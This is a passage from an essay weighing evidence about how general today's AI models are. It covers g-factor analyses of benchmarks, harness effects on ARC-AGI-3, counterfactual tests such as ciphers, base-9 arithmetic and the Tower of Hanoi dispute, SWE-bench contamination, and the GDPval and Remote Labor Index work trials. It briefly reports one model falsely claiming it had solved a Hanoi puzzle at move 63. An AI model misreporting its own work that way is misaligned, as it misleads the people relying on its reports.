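None of the four definitions requires a method that performs best across all functions weighted equally. Legg and Hutter's comes closest, but it gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that no finite system could perform strongly across all computable environments. This is true, but Legg and Hutter's scale can still rank agents that score far below the top.

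Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general" because in theory their architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess.

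Goldfeder and colleagues correctly reply that brains have limited time and memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A laptop could also compute anything computable given enough time and memory, but a laptop with no software installed isn't intelligent. Hassabis's distinction doesn't depend on his argument about computability, though. A person who can learn law, carpentry and Portuguese is general in a useful sense, even though nobody could learn a random table of a billion numbers.

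Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and fill the gaps where people are incapable. That goal also requires breadth across real tasks, so much of the disagreement is about whether to call it "general". The theorem doesn't show whether today's systems have that breadth, because it applies equally to every search method, broad or narrow. Hassabis himself doesn't think they have reached human breadth. He told an audience at Davos in January that they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

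### Do scores on different tasks rise together?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this pattern *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this work. Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI models. If the models are narrow, a model's score in translation need not predict its score in algebra.

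Here are two invented groups of four models, with the same average score in every task.

| Group | Model | Translation | Algebra | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | B | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | C | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | D | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | E | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | F | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | G | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | H | 80 | 80 | 60 |

In group 1, one of the two models that score 70 in translation scores 70 in algebra, and the other scores 30. The same is true of the two models that score 30 in translation. Knowing a model's score on one task doesn't help predict its score on another, so the correlation is zero. In group 2, translation has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tasks, and algebra and law have a correlation of 0.4 with each other.

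Factor analysis estimates a small number of hidden quantities that would account for such correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, computes the weighted total that captures the most variation. In group 1, this total captures a third of the variation, the minimum for three tasks. In group 2, it captures 78%.

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Together these explained a high proportion of the variation, but the number of factors is uncertain because the study had barely more models than tasks. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. In an earlier analysis of 1,232 models from a public leaderboard, Ilić had found that a general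 factor explained 85% of the variation.

The research organisation Epoch AI also found one dominant component when it analysed benchmark scores in 2025. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored so high on it.

These results count against the idea that each ability of a language model is improved separately. But they don't show that one mechanism inside the models does all the tasks. Hospitals with large budgets may do better at both heart surgery and eye surgery, although no surgeon performs both. Model size could have a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, and another team, as finding that capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computation used in initial training. Developers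 who use more computation usually also collect more text on every subject, so a larger model may have learned more law and, separately, more algebra.

The samples are also effectively smaller than they look, because many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few originals. A more informative experiment would train a model further on algebra alone and test whether it also got better at answering law questions.

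A general factor describes differences between models, so it can't show how broad any one of them is. Model A is good at everything even though the first group has no general factor, and Model E is bad at everything even though the second group has a strong one. If every model scored 95 on every task, there would be no variation to analyse. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply to claims that AGI has arrived, warns that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing. *AI Evaluation* (2014) similarly distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which researchers infer from them.

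### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar games

A model can do well on a large set of familiar tests because its training data contained similar questions. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to avoid this. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

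The third version consists of small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player has to explore, infer the goal and plan, without needing language or outside knowledge. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how the scoring also rewards efficiency. The score for each level is the ratio of the person's number of actions to the model's, squared and capped at 100%. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 gets 25%, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. At the launch in March, every leading model scored below 1%.

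People had solved all of the games, but not every person solved every game efficiently. At launch, the standard for each game was set by the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long.

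| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. More effort changes the score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, perhaps because much of the extra effort goes into repeating earlier reasoning. OpenAI had noticed this problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

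Neither change gave the model any information about the games. A chess player who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly, and if they played better with a notebook to record it, we would still credit the player. So it seems fair to credit Astra with most of the 99.9%, as long as "Astra" means the model with its memory features, which is what customers get. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

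Some harnesses contain much or all of the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the engineers deserve the credit for the high score. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The software vendor Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the vendor's own harness, against an official 30.16%, but the vendor measured the higher score itself.

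Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It kept track of objects and rules in a shorthand it devised as it played. However, the action count measures only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's definition also considers what a system brings to the task, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

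The games may also have become less novel since March. Opus 5 was the first model to improve greatly on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic developed it after the format was public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement over the previous Opus model. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move when a puzzle used common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, though Ning's test can't show that it did. OpenAI also had months to study the format before it released Astra.

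A program that could do only what its designers foresaw would fail ARC-AGI-3, and a narrow program would struggle with the variety of its games. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. EconoTimes (2026) adds that neither score shows whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

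### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, months before Astra, that machines already had human-level general intelligence. They reason from behaviour, as people do when they judge one another. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across subjects and real competence within them. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, which individual people lack, and they see no reason to require a body or a humanlike design. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

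Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading models have reached the first two, and that few people reach the third. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too.

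The comparison with people is fair up to a point, and it shows why we shouldn't require a general system never to make silly mistakes. But a good result in one test is better evidence of a person's other abilities than of a model's, so testing that would be sufficient for a person can miss a large gap in a model. Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also remember tomorrow what you told them today. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

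Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object more broadly to relying on tests. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies train models to pass them, and that AGI originally meant robust competence in new situations. They also describe an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

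This experiment is better evidence than their general complaint because it shows a case where matching scores concealed different behaviour. Their claim that models lack flexibility in new situations is less convincing now that Astra has learned dozens of unfamiliar games without instructions, although those games are much tidier than the real world that Quattrociocchi and colleagues have in mind.

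Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, including Emily Bender, made a related criticism in 2021. They compared benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book, which is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Any collection is finite, and somebody chose what to put in it. Bender gives two examples in her recent article. People treated ImageNet, a collection of photographs, as a measure of "visual understanding" because it was so large, and they treated SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, as a measure of "natural language understanding" because it was varied.

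Bender distinguishes three senses of generalisation. The first covers only new cases of the same kind, as when a system scores highly on unseen ImageNet photographs. The second is a learning algorithm that engineers can reuse on other data, and the third is a single system that learns as flexibly as people do. Most benchmarks test only the first, and adding more subjects to a benchmark doesn't make it a test of the third.

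A language model doesn't fit neatly into any of the three senses. It can do many tasks without retraining, which goes beyond the second sense, but its parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it falls short of the third. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to measuring flexible learning. Even on that test, Astra keeps what it learns about each game only in its notes and working history, and loses it if someone deletes them.

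Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence. He argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do. In his view, the statistical optimisation of word prediction explains what language models do, so we need not assume they are intelligent. But people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. We can also know how developers trained a model without knowing what method it learned, as the rotations in Nanda's network showed. And a model's answers on law and algebra determine how broad its abilities are, whatever explains those answers.

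## Experiments that alter familiar tasks

A language model might answer algebra questions well because it has learned a method that works on any such question, or because it saw thousands of similar questions in training. An ordinary test score doesn't show which. Researchers therefore change details of a familiar task that shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the method, such as the names, notation or length, while keeping the logic the same. If performance drops, the model was probably relying on patterns in its training data; otherwise, its method probably transfers to unfamiliar cases.

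Both inferences can be wrong. The altered task may be harder in some way the researchers overlooked, or a model may do well on it only because the altered version has been on the internet for years. Most disputes over these experiments concern one of these two problems.

### Rare ciphers and unusual arithmetic

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "efmk". The two shifts are equally easy for anyone who knows the method, but a shift of 13 is much more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

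In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones, and below 3% on each of the other 22.

The content of the message mattered too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A coded message has one right answer, however odd it sounds, so the likelihood of the answer shouldn't matter. But researchers had predicted this difference from the system's training objective, which was to predict likely text. Knowing what the designers specified therefore helped people foresee this behaviour in outline, although nobody had wanted it.

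*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeats the test with o1, an early "reasoning" model that OpenAI trained to write out long working before answering. When the hidden message was likely, o1 did about as well on a rare shift as on a common one. With less likely messages, it still did worse on the rare shift. It also wrote far more working for the rare shift, so part of the effect of unfamiliarity was now extra working instead of wrong answers. o1 is two years old, and these results may not hold for current models.

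Arithmetic in an unusual base is a similar test. In base 9, the columns stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, and there is no digit 9. When adding 75 and 48, the ones column gives 5 + 8, which is thirteen, or one nine and four ones, so the last digit is 4 and the carry is 1. The nines column gives 7 + 4 + 1, which is twelve nines, or one eighty-one and three nines, so the answer is 134. Someone who slips back into base 10 gets 123.

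In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. They also tested whether the models understood each base by asking which number comes next (in base 9, 10 follows 8). According to *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), performance dropped consistently and substantially across Wu's altered tasks, even though the models understood the instructions.

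A check like that rules out misunderstanding, but not every hidden difficulty. Other researchers had given models letter puzzles, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", using a shuffled alphabet. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that the models could solve only puzzles resembling their training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the failures to counting. With the normal alphabet, a model can supply L after K without counting, but with a shuffled one it has to find K's position in a printed list, and language models are poor at counting positions. If that is right, the puzzles unintentionally tested counting as well as analogical reasoning, and the models failed at the counting.

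### Irrelevant numbers in school problems

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues applied the same idea to school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned word problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers. In one version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, suppose Maya picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and four of Tuesday's apples are small. She still has 27 apples, but a solver who assumes every number matters may subtract the four.

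*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) redesigned this test with better controls. Adding a clause also makes a problem longer, so the researchers compared misleading clauses with harmless ones. The examples in the table are invented, and the figures for the misleading clause are approximate.

| Added clause | Example | Fall in accuracy, answer only | Fall in accuracy, with written working |
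|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | "Four of Tuesday's apples are small" | About 10 points | About 10 points |
| Harmless, with a number | "She starts at 4 o'clock" | 6.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Harmless, no number | "The sun is out" | None detectable | None detectable |

Making the problems longer didn't lower the models' accuracy, but adding an unneeded number did, even when it was only the time of day. School problems seldom contain numbers that the solver doesn't need, so the rule of thumb "use every number" would have worked on nearly all the training examples. Still, the misleading clause caused a net loss of only about one problem in ten, so the models can't have been relying on that rule alone.

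### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind began at Apple in June 2025. It involved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs means moving the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, then the largest to the target peg, and then the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. This gives 1,023 moves for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution without changing the method.

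In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and accuracy then fell to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and essentially none with nine. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Each model also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of room left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond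 a certain complexity.

*BeyondBench* (2025) reports a failure of this kind by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi. The model's first 22 moves were correct. It then tried to put disc 5 on the smaller disc 3 and went on making illegal moves. It stopped at move 63, claiming that all the discs had arrived at their destination, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves.

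Critics replied within days. The reply that drew the most attention was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen objected that the models had reached their output limits, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the models could solve larger puzzles by writing a program.

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and each move takes about 10. That leaves enough room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle but not for 13 discs, and Apple's team has since removed its results above 12. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one model saying it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

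Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving discs back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution. So lack of room to write out the moves explains the failures at 13 discs or more, but not those with fewer discs.

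The objection that some of Apple's puzzles were impossible was correct. In its River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. It has since dropped those cases. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, though it struggled with five pairs and three seats. However, the models Apple tested mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

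### Small errors and long solutions

Small errors can add up to a sudden collapse in a model's performance, so a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped understanding the puzzle. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L moves right with probability p^L.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
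|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with 10 discs whose labels were in random order, so that a model could not recite a memorised list of moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves rose, and the curve fitted a formula for accumulating errors. Apple's team had tried to rule out random slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token, and accuracy still collapsed. But this only removes the randomness in choosing tokens, and a model can make mistakes without it.

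Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found abrupt collapses on nine puzzles with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They assume that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so they take the abruptness as a sign of rules of thumb. The table shows why this doesn't follow, and they give the same p^L formula themselves. (They also list sizes for closed models whose makers don't publish them, which doesn't inspire confidence.)

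Accumulating errors don't explain all the results, though. Claude sometimes got past move 100 with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12, which would happen only by chance if the error rate were constant. The models also failed short River Crossing puzzles while getting through much longer Hanoi ones. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make these failures another effect of familiarity.

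### Answering with a program

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says the trial was too small for firm statistics. Apple's team replied that solutions to this puzzle are probably in the training data, which is a fair objection to using Hanoi. The team also compared the models to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, and asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code.

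Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, offer an answer to that question using newer models and randomly generated problems. The model has to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. It receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and has to identify which three of 12 inputs make up the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. To isolate the new term, the model must work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel it. When 255 terms are known, about half are active in each example, so this takes roughly 4,000 small calculations.

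| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

This year's models still collapse on long exact calculations when they have to do them in words, but they can write code that avoids the collapse on unpublished problems. Koplow and colleagues also let two small models solve one step with code, then left the working program in view but stopped them from running it. On the next step, their accuracy was below 1%. This fits Apple's finding that supplying the procedure doesn't help. Even with a correct method in view, a model can be unable to carry it out thousands of times without error.

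Engineers can also reduce the errors without using a program to solve the puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that completed the 1,048,575 moves required for twenty discs without a mistake. Part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the system around the models.

### Coding problems that models had already seen

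Researchers usually have to infer a model's familiarity with a task from a drop in performance when the task is altered. In February 2026, however, OpenAI found direct evidence that models were familiar with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix the code, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. Companies had used the scores for well over a year to show how good their models were at programming.

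The original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. In one case Gemini received only a problem's identification code and produced the description and the repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

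Memory was especially useful where the tests were flawed. One problem's hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem statement. A model that remembers the original fix could pass these tests, though a good programmer would probably fail them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one such problem it recalled a required detail from the software's later release notes.

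OpenAI also examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These faults lowered some scores and memorisation raised others, so nobody can tell from the total how well a model programs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken.

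### How people do on altered tasks

People also make mistakes when someone alters a familiar question. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a closer parallel in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people fail to see that they must turn over the A and the 7 to test the rule. In a version with the same logic, the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18, and most people know at once to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

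A lower score on an altered task is therefore not enough to conclude that a model doesn't reason, unless we would conclude the same about people whose scores fall. A fair comparison would give people and models both versions of the task, with the same instructions and marking, and compare how far each group's score falls. It would also let people use pen and paper, because a model without code can still reread everything it has written. Few people could dictate 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves from memory, but that doesn't mean they can't reason.

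Human scores can help explain why a model does badly on a test. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. Different people sat the two exams, but the 2025 questions were apparently no harder. This suggests that the models had seen some of the 2024 questions in training. Without the human scores, the natural explanation would have been that the 2025 exam was harder.

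### Uneven ability and its origin

These failures on unfamiliar tasks count against the larger claims about breadth, particularly for older models. GPT-4 could decode messages that used three of the cipher's shifts, but hardly any of the others. Its ability was uneven rather than narrow, though, and was generally strongest on tasks with the most examples in the training text. How uneven a current model looks depends on whether it can run code, much as its ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness.

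The unevenness is evidence against the view that a model only does what its designers programmed, though it is sometimes offered as proof of that view. A programmer who wrote a cipher decoder would make the shift a variable, so the program would handle a shift of 12 as easily as one of 13. The model's success with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and its failure with nearly all others, instead follows how often examples of each appear in the training text. This supports Edesess's version of the sceptical claim, that behaviour comes from a general aim and a great deal of text.

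Hand-written programs are also brittle, but they fail where their authors left something out, as MYCIN did with its cholera patient. GPT-4 failed at a shift of 12 although it had learned a partly working method for a shift of 13 in training, and no engineer had written that method or its limits.

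## Trials on real work and observation of systems in use

Puzzles and exam questions are easy to mark, but they are only substitutes for the work people want done, so researchers have started giving language models paid jobs. Regulators and statisticians also record which AI products organisations use. Most of this evidence is about how broad today's systems are, and a little concerns where their behaviour comes from. The statistics also show how much measured use depends on what people count as AI.

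### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale in the United States and publishes a list of those that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September, 76% of them in radiology. The share was the same at the end of March, when radiology accounted for 1,164 of 1,524 devices, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* notes that many specialties that do a large part of American clinical work have few such devices.

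Most of these devices do one job. LumineticsCore, for example, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and cannot read a chest X-ray. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025), a review of 1,016 authorisations, found that image analysis was the most common use. More than 100 devices used AI to generate data, but none used a large language model. The list now has about 600 more entries than the review covered, so some listed devices may now use one. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain language models, which would make them easier to count.

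Bender's description of AI products as "purpose-built" fits this list very well. But the FDA authorises each device for a stated medical use, so the list would contain narrow products even if companies had built them all from one versatile model. The list is therefore good evidence of what companies sell to hospitals but much weaker evidence of what the technology can do.

The FDA warns that the list is incomplete. It finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries of their authorisations, so it could miss a device that uses machine learning if the summary describes the method in other words.

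### Office tasks in 44 occupations

In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of whether language models can do professional work. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product and picked 44 occupations in which people work largely on computers (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each, 1,320 in all. The experts averaged 14 years' experience, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

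In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. *GDPval Benchmark Design* explains that an expert from the same occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and either prefers one or calls it a tie.

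In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 38.8% and the older GPT-4o 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. TechRadar calls these win rates, but they probably include ties, since *GDPval Benchmark Design* puts Claude's wins and ties together at roughly 50%. A competitor's model came first, which makes it less likely that OpenAI designed the test to favour its own.

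By February 2026, the best score was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%. Graders preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% ties. More recent results don't show how models compare with people. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis's version of the test with 1,890 points, but that version includes no human work. One AI model judges the work of others in pairs, and the results are used to rank them as in chess. In November, OpenAI reported results on an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives no absolute score.

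Even 74% doesn't mean that a model could do three-quarters of these people's jobs. Each GDPval task comes as a single, complete request, so the model never has to find out what a client wants or search through a disorganised folder. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks concern a period that was in the future when the task was written but has since passed. One is to forecast the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

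### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real commissions. The researchers collected 550 past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some very long ones raise the mean to 28.9 hours. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations.

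An AI agent, a model that can use software over many steps, receives the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In the newest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move Fable's score by nearly five percentage points either way, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects.

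The researchers had also given the later agents more resources. The first agents had one hour and $30 of computing per project, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software. The latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better conditions.

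Poor work can be hard to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to see the problem. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI agent as the judge. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. But the agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking relative progress.

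### The gap between the two tests

Models improved between the two latest results, so comparing one model's scores on both tests is fairer. GPT-5.2 has scores on both, although it ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin of tasks** | Experts wrote them for the test | Clients had paid for them |
| **Usual output** | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, audio, 3D models and designs |
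| **Average human time** | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| **GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's** | 71% | 2.5% |

Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the longer projects in the RLI and to models being weaker at images and sound than at text. The later RLI results suggest that length matters less than they thought, because models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game.

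The kind of output is therefore probably the main reason. The first agents' few successes on the RLI included reports and data retrieval, which most resemble GDPval's tasks. Most of their failures involved amateurish or incomplete work.

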